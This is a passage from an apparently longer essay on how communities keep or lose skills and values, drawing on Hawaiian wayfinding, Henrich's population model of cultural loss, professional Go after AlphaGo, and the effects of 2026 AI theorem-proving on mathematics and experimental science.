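A navigator starts by memorising a star compass, which divides the horizon into 32 points according to where particular stars rise and set, so that a star low in the sky marks a direction. When clouds hide the stars, the navigator steers by the swells, the long waves that steady winds and distant storms send across the ocean. Several swells may cross at once, and the navigator has to tell them apart by how the canoe moves. The navigator also constantly corrects the course for wind and current. Cultural Survival reports that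 navigators do this for weeks without sleeping more than 20 minutes at a time.

A canoe that sails one degree off course for 2,500 miles misses its target by about 44 miles, which is too far to see a low island. But some birds sleep on land and fish up to 50 miles out to sea, so an island with such birds is in effect a target 100 miles wide. Clouds that form over land and swells that bounce off the shore also help the navigator find it.

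Someone could learn the star compass from a diagram, but feeling one swell beneath another is tacit knowledge. Teachers used to put children in the sea to float until they could do it. Piailug's grandfather chose him as a future navigator when he was one, and he was sailing at five.

### The capsize and the apprenticeship

In March 1978 the Hawaiians set out for Tahiti without Piailug. They left in stormy weather, with a poorly prepared canoe and no escort boat, and capsized a few hours later. Eddie Aikau, a lifeguard and famous surfer, paddled away on his surfboard to get help and was never found. An airliner happened to spot the others. Afterwards some Hawaiians wanted to put the canoe in a museum.

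Thompson went to Micronesia and asked Piailug to teach the Hawaiians to find Tahiti themselves. Piailug came to Hawaiʻi and stayed for more than two years. He considered his pupils, who were in their twenties, too old. They partly made up for their late start at a planetarium, where the lecturer Will Kyselka spent 300 to 400 hours teaching them the stars. Thompson and Piailug also went to a lookout on the coast about 200 times to study the sky and waves at sunrise and sunset. In 1980 Thompson navigated to Tahiti and back, with Piailug aboard to prevent serious mistakes.

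Meanwhile the practice was declining on Satawal, the island it came from. Piailug complained that there were fewer and fewer canoes and that the children were not learning. The Hawaiian revival helped to restore the practice there. In 2007 the Hawaiians sailed to Satawal to give Piailug a canoe they had built for him. He then held a Pwo, the ceremony that makes someone a master navigator, for five Hawaiians and 11 people from Satawal. Thompson says it was the first in 50 years, and that Piailug was the only person left on the island who remembered how to hold one.

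By then Thompson counted 17 or 18 deep-sea voyaging canoes. He counted none before Hōkūleʻa, so he must have left out Micronesia. *Polynesian Wayfinding* (Randall, 2026) describes ten Hawaiian sailors who crossed 1,600 miles of ocean without a compass or GPS. Hōkūleʻa and a newer canoe, Hikianalia, reached New Zealand in November 2025. They were still there in late September 2026, when gales delayed their departure for Fiji and Tuvalu, according to Maui Now's *Hōkūleʻa and Hikianalia voyage to Fiji and Tuvalu postponed due to weather* (2026).

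### What came back and what is new

Hawaiians can again cross an ocean without instruments, but they use Thompson's adaptation of Piailug's Micronesian system rather than their ancestors' methods. Chad Kalepa Baybayan, one of the five Hawaiians in the 2007 ceremony, told Cultural Survival that his navigation was "not at all the same" as his ancestors', though he thought it recaptured the spirit. The ceremonies were also unfamiliar. Thompson remembers that everybody was confused when the society held a Hawaiian ritual the day before the launch in the 1970s.

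Some of the values aboard are new too. Navigators used to be men, with a few exceptions. Baybayan's daughter Kala, who also learned to navigate, says the urgency of passing on the skills made people readier to accept women. Te Ara names Piʻikea Miller, who sailed back from Easter Island in 2000, as the first woman navigator of modern times. If there had been plenty of male apprentices, navigators might have kept the old rule. But Americans' views of women's work had already changed a lot by then, so the shortage of navigators was probably not the only reason women were accepted.

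Thompson says that after Aikau's death the crew's core value became caring for one another and bringing everyone home. Their later conduct supports this. In 1978 they sailed into a storm, whereas in July 2026 the society added a year to its current voyage because forecasters expected dangerous El Niño weather, as Big Island Now's *Moananuiākea Voyage update* (2026) reports. Better forecasts make caution easier, but a year's delay is still a large sacrifice for safety. Piailug had already told the 1976 crew to obey him and be good brothers, so the value was not entirely new, but they seem to have started caring about it only after the disaster.

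### Whether the canoe changed Hawaiʻi

Voyagers make much larger claims for the canoe, crediting it with restoring Hawaiians' pride and their care for the land and sea. The timing complicates these claims. Malama Maui's *Guided by the Stars* traces the Hawaiian Renaissance, a political and cultural movement, to resistance against assimilation in the late 1960s, and concludes that the 1976 voyage "further stoked" it. The Voyaging Society was founded during this movement, so the canoe came out of the renaissance before contributing to it. Thompson, too, had felt cut off from his ancestors since his schooldays, when he had only half a semester of Hawaiian history.

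The evidence is strongest for identity. People who never sailed on the canoe could take pride in a voyage that scholars had called impossible, which is the kind of spread that step 2 requires. The slow method mattered because a voyage made with a compass would not have shown what their ancestors could do. But onlookers needed only to hear that the voyage had succeeded, and did not have to learn navigation or adopt the standards by which navigators judge each other.

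The case is weaker for language. Thompson says the canoe's main effect was on education, but he gives no figures for Hawaiian-language schooling. The Tahitians who greeted Hōkūleʻa had kept their language and their stories of great navigators without voyaging canoes, so a language can evidently survive without such canoes. Kala Baybayan studied Hawaiian at college and then joined a crew that spoke nothing else, so for her, at least, the canoe was somewhere to use a language she had learned in class.

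Voyaging and conservation seem to influence each other. Thompson says that a 1995 voyage to Alaska, where people fiercely guarded their natural resources, made the crew see the decline of Hawaiʻi's forests and reefs differently. ʻIhilani Garcia, one of Kala Baybayan's pupils on Maui, had worked for a group that protects a watershed, and what she learned there about the land shaped how she approached the canoe. These accounts come from people who stayed with voyaging, and they may have cared more than most about the land and sea from the start.

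### How a group can lose a skill it still needs

Other Pacific islanders lost their canoes without replacing them with anything better. In the early twentieth century, the people of the Torres Islands, in what is now Vanuatu, had only bamboo rafts too flimsy to travel beyond their island group. Yet they had suitable timber, and their ancestors must have arrived in something sturdier. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) cites this case and offers a mathematical model of how such losses could happen.

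In the model, each generation has N learners, who all copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. Most do worse than that person. The most common shortfall is α, and β measures how widely the results spread. Henrich assumes the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, so a few learners surpass their teacher through luck or a useful mistake.

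Two properties of this curve are enough to derive the result. If the most common skill level in a generation is m, then:

- average skill = m + 0.577β
- expected skill of the best of N people = m + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The best person is therefore β ln N above the average. The next generation's average falls short of that person by α − 0.577β, since its most common level is α lower and its average is 0.577β above its most common level. Subtracting the loss from the gain gives the change in average skill per generation:

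change = β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill holds steady when this is zero, so the break-even number of learners is:

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

The group needs about 83 learners to keep the skill if α/β is 5, and about 616 if it is 7. *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (Henrich, 2006) gives the example of an archery master who scores 150 and trains pupils whose most likely score is 120 points lower (α), with a spread set by a β of 20. With 1,000 pupils, the best should score about 180, so the next master is better than the last. With ten pupils, the best should score only about 88, so the following class learns from a much weaker master.

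Nobody has measured α and β for navigation. But if the 16 people in Piailug's 2007 ceremony had been the only learners, the model implies they could have sustained only skills with an α/β below about 3.3.

### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain technological change in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used only about two dozen kinds of tool, while Aboriginal people across the strait had most of these and hundreds more. Henrich argues that the islanders had lost bone tools, warm clothing and perhaps fishing, while their stone tools had slightly improved. The model can produce this mixture because a smaller pool of learners may still be large enough to sustain the easier skills. However, the pool has to shrink a great deal to have much effect. A fall from 4,000 learners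 to 1,000 lowers the highest sustainable α/β only from about 8.9 to 7.5.

In *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, Read (2006) objects that the Tasmanians' tools were good enough for what they had to do. On this view, people drop a skill when they find another technology or change how they get food, not because they lack experts to copy.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) point out in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that the result depends on learners copying the best person available, whereas people in small societies seem to learn mostly from their parents. Learners can also make up for a weaker teacher by practising more. Bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and these were fairly simple. Tasmanians later made baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and shell necklaces, all of which were harder to make. Vaesen and colleagues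 also found eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation, and in six of them population size had no effect on cultural complexity.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues' reply, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, answers the point about parents well. If only some learners copy the best person and the rest copy their parents, skill changes more slowly, but the break-even number stays the same. The reply also argues that most of the negative studies wrongly used census populations, when the model concerns everyone who shares know-how, including neighbouring groups. That is reasonable, but it makes the model harder to test, because few records show who learned from whom.

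Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper, so their reply adds no support for the case the model was built to explain. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits among 40 farming and herding groups, although Collard later co-wrote the critique. Some laboratory experiments also support the model. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, paper planes did not improve over the generations when people could learn from two or four earlier makers, though they did when people could learn from only one. The extra examples may have been too much to remember.

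### Why values are different

Henrich's 2006 paper applies the same logic to any part of culture, including values, that people learn imperfectly from successful or prestigious others. But the model works only when learners can see who is best. Archers have scores, and everyone aboard a canoe finds out whether the navigator has found the island. It is harder to see who is the most honest person in a village, and people with different values will disagree about whom to copy.

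People may also copy values differently from skills. Henrich and colleagues describe an experiment in which people tended to copy the most successful person when some choices clearly paid better, but copied the majority more often when the aim was to match everybody else. Many shared values, such as rules about who may join a crew, resemble the second situation. Vaesen and colleagues report no link between population size and skill in simulations where everyone follows the majority. A small community might therefore keep a value as long as most of its members hold it.

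The term −α is also a problem because it counts departures from the expert as losses. That makes sense for technique, where most departures are mistakes, but a departure from a teacher's values may be an improvement. If researchers scored Hawaiian crews on how faithfully they copied the old rule against women navigators, accepting Piʻikea Miller would count as a loss of skill.

The model is relevant to values that do depend on a skill. If MacIntyre is right about internal goods, only people with experience of navigation can fully recognise when someone has done it beautifully, so that standard of beauty would disappear with the navigators. Pride in being descended from navigators could last much longer.

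### What a recovery takes

The Hawaiians needed a living teacher, because no story or drawing could have taught them to feel a swell. Britain's sieve makers could revive their craft after it had died out because they had old sieves to take apart, but a voyage leaves no such object behind. The teacher also had to be willing. Piailug had never before brought outsiders into the Pwo, and when Thompson first asked him to teach, he gave the same answer as Tevake.

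The learners needed time and a reason to spend it on voyaging. Thompson says that crew members, all volunteers with jobs and families, usually give four years to a voyage: two to train, one to sail and one to recover. Unlike Ashbee's Guild, they didn't need to sell anything, and cheap flights to Tahiti were no substitute for what they wanted. This kind of motive can protect a practice from the market, but it has to appeal to each new generation.

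Cultural Survival warns that Hawaiʻi could lose the techniques again because it has so few navigators. Piailug's standard for becoming a master puts pressure on them to teach. When Thompson called him a master in 1979, Piailug angrily replied that a navigator becomes one only when his own master has died and there is a student to carry on the work.

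## Go since 2016: a practice that continued after machines surpassed its masters

Unlike Hawaiian navigators, who cross the ocean without satellite positioning to check their steering, professional Go players have chosen to learn from machines. A program beat one of the best of them in 2016, and they now train daily with programs that normally beat even the strongest professionals on equal terms. They still compete, teach and win prizes, but they are no longer the best judges of their own game.

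### The game, its schools and the match in Seoul

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board. The rules are short, but there are far too many possible games for anyone to find the best move by calculation alone. Players develop their judgement over years, partly by reviewing finished games with their opponents.

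*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes the hereditary schools whose players competed before Japan's shoguns, and the professional institutes that Japan and Korea founded in the twentieth century. Children still train at specialist schools. Shin Jin-seo, the South Korean who tops the world rankings, learned from his father, who ran one. He moved to Seoul at 12 and turned professional four months later, according to Kim Eun-young's interview in the Busan Ilbo, *Not That I Beat AI* (2026).

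Masters used to have great authority. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, judged a popular move in a standard opening to be poor. Professionals soon stopped playing the move, although those who used it had won reasonably often.

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games in Seoul against the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. Experts had thought such a result was at least ten years away, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). AlphaGo also departed from traditions that players trusted. It estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would choose its famous move 37 (*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, Brinkmann et al., 2022). In 2017 a later version beat Ke Jie, then ranked first. Ke concluded that computers had shown humans to be "completely wrong" about Go (quoted in *How Artificial Intelligence Can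 Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, Gobet and Sala, 2019). From 2017, anyone could download a free program of superhuman strength.

### Better moves, and new ones

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game, so this comes to roughly 98,000 games. For every move, they had the free program KataGo choose what it would have played in the same position and estimate the chance of winning after each choice:

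decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 55 percent chance of winning and the human's gives 52 percent, the human's move scores 97.

To measure novelty, they found the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in the database, and subtracted that move's number from 60. A game that left known sequences at move 10 scores 50.

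Decision quality had hardly changed for 66 years, but it rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Before the change, by KataGo's estimate, the first new move in a game was on average about 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, the other moves improved by 0.60 points and the new ones by 1.11, which narrowed the gap to 0.09 points.

Shin and colleagues found several signs that the players had done more than memorise what the programs showed them. About 40 percent of human moves matched KataGo's first choice, but the other 60 percent improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though by move 21 about 99 percent of games have reached a sequence nobody has played before. These checks don't rule out all copying, because a move that differs from KataGo's first choice could still be its second choice, which the player learned from the program.

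Some evidence also suggests that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a study in which Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The soldiers may also have had less time to practise, but the result fits the timing in the larger study.

How much better the players became is disputed. A competitive player who blogs as TuesdayBornWhale argues in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025) that the same data show a minimal effect on human performance. But a gain of 0.6 points a move adds up to about 18 points by the end of the opening, since each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves. However, KataGo calculates win rates as if the rest of the game will be played at its own level, and a human can easily lose such a lead after the opening,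 in the moves the study leaves out.

The study also evaluates players' moves with KataGo, a program that players learn from. A player who chose a slightly weaker move because it led to a more beautiful game would score lower, and the novelty score does not distinguish a new strategic idea from a trivial variation. Shin and colleagues leave open how styles of play changed.

### Whether players have become more alike

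Players can all abandon the old sequences and still settle on the same new ones, so a rise in novelty does not mean a rise in variety. Beheim measured variety directly in 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024, looking at the first two moves. If p is the share of games that use a particular opening, then:

effective number of openings = exp(−Σ p ln p)

If two openings are equally popular, the effective number of openings is 2. If one of the two accounts for 90 percent of games, the effective number falls to about 1.4. Players have tried 256 different openings over the four centuries, but some are so much more popular than others that the effective number is only about 11.

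This variety fell after the mid-1980s and reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo's victory. It rose moderately when superhuman programs arrived. The mix of openings changed abruptly in 2018, but the pace of change soon returned to its earlier level. Beheim notes that the long decline coincided with a shift from many small groups of players to a few large ones. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) therefore warns against blaming AI for a convergence that the internet and a more connected community may have started.

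The first two moves are a small part of a game that can last more than 200. Evidence from whole games suggests that human play has moved towards the machines'. Brinkmann and colleagues cite work in which a program replayed three centuries of human games, and its choices matched the players' much more often in games played after 2017. According to a February 2026 article that Fanatical Futurist reposted as *AI and intelligence*, Shin Jin-seo's moves match AI's 37.5 percent of the time, compared with an average of 28.5 percent among players in a 2022 Korean study.

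Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, studied a different feature: how strongly one move can affect several parts of the board at once. Professional games since 2016 leave more of these connected fights unresolved than earlier games did, and in this respect they resemble games between strong programs. But this increase began around 2008. Cerioli and colleagues point out that Go programs were improving then, but the programs were still at amateur level, so professionals had little to learn from them. Something else probably started the change, and AI then sped it up.

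Players' moves seem to match AI's more often than they used to. It is much less clear that AI has reduced the variety of their openings, which was already low.

### An art or an answer sheet

Lee Sedol retired in 2019. In Yeon Ji-an's interview *A Go Life Shaken by AlphaGo* (2026), he said he had learned Go as an art, which ought to have no right answer, but players now in effect study from an answer sheet. He had hoped to inspire people by advancing the technique of the game or showing others a new direction. Once players had to understand and follow AI, he felt he could no longer do this, and his profession lost its meaning.

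Lee could still have played, and he still had an audience. The value he lost was originality, in the strong sense of finding something that all players would learn from. Players copied authorities before 2016 too, as they did when Go Seigen condemned a popular move. But a gifted child could hope to match Go Seigen and overrule him, and no one can hope to do that to KataGo. Human masters can also usually explain their judgments. Michelle Kim's *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (2026), in MIT Technology Review, reports that even top professionals do not understand all of AI's moves. One told her that AI seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension".

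Before a match, Shin Jin-seo spends most of his waking hours studying KataGo, constantly asking himself why it chose a move. He calls this "almost like an ascetic practice". In July 2026 he beat KataGo two games to one, according to Guancha (2026). He began each game with two extra stones, worth a lead of about 18 points, and had five hours to think, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. He told the Busan Ilbo that humans still could not hold out against AI in an even game, and that AI was something to understand rather than imitate.

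Both men care about goods that MacIntyre would call internal to Go. Lee wanted to add to what everyone knew about the game, and Shin Jin-seo wants to understand it better than he did before. AI has made it much harder for players to add to that shared knowledge, but it has given them far more material for improving their own understanding.

Lee's own view is mixed. Jang Min-kwon's *The More You Use AI, the More New "Human Moves" Appear* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he likened the gap between himself and Shin Jin-seo to the one between heaven and earth, and said Go had shown how quickly people improve by learning from AI. But neither man is typical. Lee suffered the most famous defeat in the game's history and Shin leads the game in its new form, so their interviews don't show what an ordinary twelve-year-old at a Go school now comes to care about.

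### Who can learn, and who still plays

Learners far from Seoul or Tokyo once had little chance of regular lessons from a master, but now anyone with a decent computer can have every move evaluated by a superhuman program. Lee expects AI teaching to make Go easier to take up, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*. In the forum thread *Google's recent interview with the legendary Lee Sedol 8 years after AlphaGo*, players discussing another interview understood him to mean that professional Go had become less enjoyable, while amateurs had gained from wider access. He also advised learners to learn some basics before studying with AI. The article that Fanatical Futurist reposted links wider access to the rise of more women players, who had fewer chances to train with the strongest men.

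Defeat does not appear to have driven people away from Go. Lee (2024) wrote in *8 years later* that the game became even more popular in Korea after the match. Beheim's database contains about 3,700 games a year between humans from 2016 to mid-2024, compared with about 2,350 a year from 1992 to 2015. Part of this increase may reflect better record-keeping, and the database covers people who already play at a high level. The number of children entering Go schools would be better evidence of whether Go can replace its players.

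Chess went through the same change earlier. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and chess has since become far more popular, with huge numbers of people playing and watching online. Beheim reports that skill rose noticeably in the early 2000s, especially among younger players. But play may have become less varied. In *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024), groups of players who had received more AI feedback used a narrower range of openings (a correlation of −0.59), and 60 percent of the experts surveyed in *Mixture of Masters* (2026) thought that heavy reliance on AI had reduced differences in style. All the experts still thought surprise mattered in games between humans. The move a chess program ranks highest can be a poor choice against someone who has memorised the reply, so players have a practical reason to vary their moves.

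### Who decides what good play is

Go has survived and its players have become more skilful, but we can't tell from this whether it still forms values. It could survive as a contest in reproducing KataGo's choices, with players' scores rising every year and players caring about little else. Whether Go forms values depends more on who decides what counts as good play.

Players now defer to the machine on which move is most likely to win, but winning was never their only standard. Beheim points out that the programs' advice doesn't account for elegance, excitement or mental fatigue, all of which matter to people. Players can still admire a graceful game, or avoid a line that only a machine could follow up correctly. A beginner can also still learn patience, or how to face the truth about a lost game, perhaps more easily now that a program's assessment of mistakes isn't softened by politeness.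 So step 1 seems largely safe in Go, at least for values that newcomers adopt from older players.

It is harder to say whether players can still originate standards. In the early 1930s young professionals, including Go Seigen, overturned opening theory that had lasted for generations. A player with an equally radical idea today can check it against KataGo the same evening, and will probably drop it if the program rates it poorly. This saves years of work on bad ideas, but a new conception of strategy has little chance of spreading unless the program rates it well. Dewey might have been less worried, since he thought new aims arise from unexpected results, and AlphaGo produced many. The improvement in moves that differ from KataGo's first choice gives his view some support.

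The rules of Go determine who has won, so a player who disagrees with KataGo about a move is usually mistaken. Values outside games differ because no such rule settles, for example, whether loyalty matters more than fairness. If people deferred to a machine on that question as players defer to KataGo, they would give up a judgement that no score could show to be wrong.

Go is also unusual because it makes no product that people need. Machines could displace the weavers of Lancashire because customers wanted cloth and cared little who made it. People watch Go to see other people play, so a stronger program does not take the players' place. Go's survival is therefore good evidence about sports and performances but weak evidence about work that society needs for its products, including mathematics, where machines can now prove theorems that other people want to use. Teaching is the closest thing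 Go has to a product, and programs do compete with the masters there. Pupils who once needed a professional to point out a mistake can now use KataGo, which shows them a better move but cannot give them a reason to care about playing it.

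## Mathematics and experimental science in 2026: practices being displaced now

For most of history, at least one person understood each new proof, so mathematicians seldom had to ask whether they valued the proof or the understanding more. In his 1994 paper *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the geometer William Thurston argued that mathematicians succeed by helping people think more clearly about mathematics, not by adding to a stock of theorems. One of his examples was Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's proof that four colours are enough for any map, which relied on an enormous computer calculation. Thurston thought the controversy over the proof had little to do with doubts about the result and arose because people wanted to understand why it was true. In 2026, AI systems began to prove theorems faster than anyone could read the proofs.

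### How a newcomer learns what a proof is

When Thurston began graduate study at Berkeley, he did not really understand what a proof was. He learned by going to seminars, reading papers and talking to other students. People in each field knew which results they could rely on and which published theorems were false. This made him suspicious at first, but when he asked whether an idea was established, people could explain it or send him to someone who could. He came to think that mathematical knowledge existed mainly in the minds of a community, and that written papers only supported it. He thought mathematicians were not very good at checking a proof line by line, but were good at sensing where it might be weak.

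Much of this is tacit knowledge, and some of it concerns values. Students get practice in admitting mistakes when they question their elders' results and have to answer questions about their own. Thurston wrote that mathematicians avoid endless arguments because they listen to one another and "are prepared to be convinced by others". But he also described audiences who get lost in the first five minutes of a talk and sit in silence for the rest, so not all mathematicians learn to admit confusion.

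Thurston was partly defending himself. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had described his best-known result as "a grand insight delivered with beautiful but insufficient hints", and according to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026), people often forget this context. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn warned that a mathematician of such extraordinary power should be careful about generalizing from his own experience to what others need, because less gifted readers may need a full written proof before they can understand anything.

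Thurston saw in his own career what can happen when results arrive too fast. As a student he worked on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and quickly proved several dramatic theorems. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the field because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He thought the field still had interesting questions, and he blamed his papers, which were too hard for newcomers to learn from, and the lack of credit left for anyone else.

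In his next field, the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, Thurston concentrated on teaching people how he thought. He sent notes to about 1,200 people and was slow to publish theorems he already knew how to prove, which left others room to prove them, and the field thrived. The two fields differed in other ways, and Thurston was judging his own influence, but his experience suggests that publishing many correct results quickly can drive other mathematicians out of a field.

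### What AI proved

In January 2026 Jeremy Avigad, a mathematician and philosopher at Carnegie Mellon, was still telling audiences that AI had not substantially affected mathematics. By November he had a long list of AI results to report in a talk, *The Future of Mathematics* (2026). In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a longstanding problem in combinatorics. In July Anthropic's Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems.

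For 235 of these problems, OpenAI also supplied at least part of a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI estimates that finding the solutions to an earlier set of ten problems cost about $2,000 in computing at its customer prices.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in the language. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had verified every step.

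Nobody has a version that a person could read. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading it at two minutes a page, eight hours a day, would take almost three years.

The proof is still useful because many theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now rely on them. Thurston accepted that people sometimes want a result only to quote it. But he compared chasing theorems to printing out the first 10,000 primes, which beginners with computers sometimes did before realising that they had wanted understanding rather than a list.

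### What mathematicians say their work is for

Many mathematicians have responded to AI on Proofs and Prompts, a blog launched in August that had 179 posts by 12 November. One post, *Letter to a worried student* (2026), is an email to a student from David Madore, who teaches at Télécom Paris. Madore writes that the goal of mathematics is to understand the world and that open problems were meant as milestones on the way, but that AI companies now collect them "like trophies". Madore also blames mathematicians for treating their subject as a race for results.

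Collas (2026) makes a similar criticism in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, arguing that the part of mathematics machines now produce was always a residue of the real work, and that the field's reward system confused the two long before AI. Thurston made the same complaint in 1994, writing that the emphasis on credit for theorems held mathematics back. The conflict between understanding and credit therefore predates AI. But as long as people had to understand a problem to solve it, rewarding solutions also rewarded understanding, and now it may not.

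Some mathematicians care most about truth. In *Navigating the AI crisis*, Aougab (2026) argues that this view implies society should divide its money for mathematics among people and machines according to how many truths each can find. Aougab rejects that conclusion, holding that mathematics is by definition a human practice. This reply won't persuade everyone, since a government that wants theorems can buy them from an AI company whether or not the company's work counts as mathematics. Defenders of human mathematics also need to explain what people gain when some of them understand the theorems.

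In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT argue that people will still have to decide which questions matter, explain results, teach, and keep mathematics alive as part of human culture. They concede that AI may eventually become better at choosing questions too. Avigad adds that people need mathematics to use AI safely and to keep control of their own decisions. According to The Decoder, the mathematician Terence Tao expects there to be too many proofs, so mathematicians will have to decide which results matter and how to present them. He thinks this could leave the field stronger.

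### Whether anyone will still train

Daniel Litt is much less hopeful. In August he saw a chance of a world in which "human expertise in mathematics is totally lost" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned of a "severe misalignment of AI in mathematics". Avigad reports that more than 8,000 people have endorsed their statement.

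The advice to students varies just as widely. Madore promised the worried student nothing and wrote that a decision to leave would be fully understandable, but also that driving away promising students would be the greatest harm AI had done to mathematics. In *Letter to young mathematicians* (2026), Sinisa Slijepcevic, a professor in Zagreb who also runs a company, calls the upheaval creative destruction and tells students that the world needs mathematicians more than ever. Etingof and Gerovitch want universities to rely less on published papers and more on talks, discussion, oral examinations and mentoring when they train students and hire.

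This last proposal would preserve much of what Thurston described, since he learned the standards of proof by talking to people. It also addresses a weakness in the optimists' case. Mathematicians need taste to judge which of a thousand new theorems matter, and they have usually acquired it by struggling with problems themselves. Students can still struggle with problems that machines have already solved. They have always spent years on exercises with known answers, and Thurston counted rediscovering old mathematics among the joys of the subject.

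The reward for a career in research is harder to replace. In *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (2026), Arpan Sadhukhan, a postdoctoral researcher in India, describes enjoying an idea even when it is already known, but being happier when it seems new. Sadhukhan has used AI heavily in a few papers and felt the difference. Lee Sedol described a similar loss in Go, but mathematicians, unlike Go professionals, have no paying audience to keep them at work.

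The history of foliation theory after Thurston's work makes the pessimists' fear reasonable. Students left that field because the new results were hard to learn from and little credit remained, and both reasons now apply to much of mathematics. Those students could move to another part of mathematics, but a student who gives up now might have to leave the subject altogether, or might stay because other professions look no safer. Etingof and Gerovitch mention that some young people are having second thoughts. The number of doctoral applicants over the next few years will be better evidence than any of these letters.

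### More ideas than anyone can test

Experimental science is changing differently from mathematics, because scientists still have to grow cells or wait for reactions. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. They also reported spending substantial time checking AI output.

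These are scientists' own estimates, and most of the study's authors work for Google, which sells AI. But we would expect such a backlog if AI speeds up some stages of research and not others. Suppose a project takes five months of reading, planning and analysis and five months in the laboratory. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the project still takes five and a half months, five of them in the laboratory. Interviewed in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu said that discovery still depends on the kinds of tasks that AI may not yet do very well.

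For now, AI seems to be making slow testing scarcer relative to ideas, not obsolete. Experimenters could enjoy a boom like the one Lancashire's handloom weavers had when yarn became cheap, but that boom could end if robots become able to do most laboratory work.

A backlog also means scientists have more choices to make. With ten plausible hypotheses and time to test one, they have to decide what is most worth knowing, which is partly a value judgement. But they may get less practice at thinking of hypotheses, which is part of learning to tell a good one from a bad one.

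### Whether AI narrows what scientists study

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI use was associated with a 4.63 percent smaller range of topics across science as a whole, and with scientists engaging 22 percent less with one another's work. Hao and colleagues think this is because AI draws researchers towards questions that already have plenty of data.

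A fall of under 5 percent is small, and because this is a comparison rather than an experiment, AI may not be the cause. Ambitious scientists may be quicker both to adopt AI and to join crowded fields. The papers also go back to long before chatbots, so the figure may not reflect the effects of the tools scientists use now. In more recent evidence from Codreanu and colleagues, scientists reported a shift towards safer questions, but also more insights from other fields.

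Chatbots might also narrow research: if thousands of scientists take suggestions from the same few models, they may come to find the same questions interesting. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on an OpenAI plan for academics. When scientists were exploring possible directions, they often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate. Once they were developing a particular question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked ChatGPT to evaluate or refine it.

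Scientists were never very independent in choosing problems, though. Thurston observed that mathematicians follow fads because they don't like to be lonely, and that they would probably prove more theorems if they spread out more evenly. An AI system doesn't need company, so it could also help with problems that people have neglected.

### Two papers a month

On 1 October 2026 arXiv, the largest server for papers not yet peer reviewed, limited everyone to two submissions a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers, and volunteer moderators only had to restrain the few who far exceeded it. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then almost doubled again in two years, to 40,363. Those 40,363 submissions led to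 nearly 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators. arXiv calls the limit a stopgap and still allows authors to use AI.

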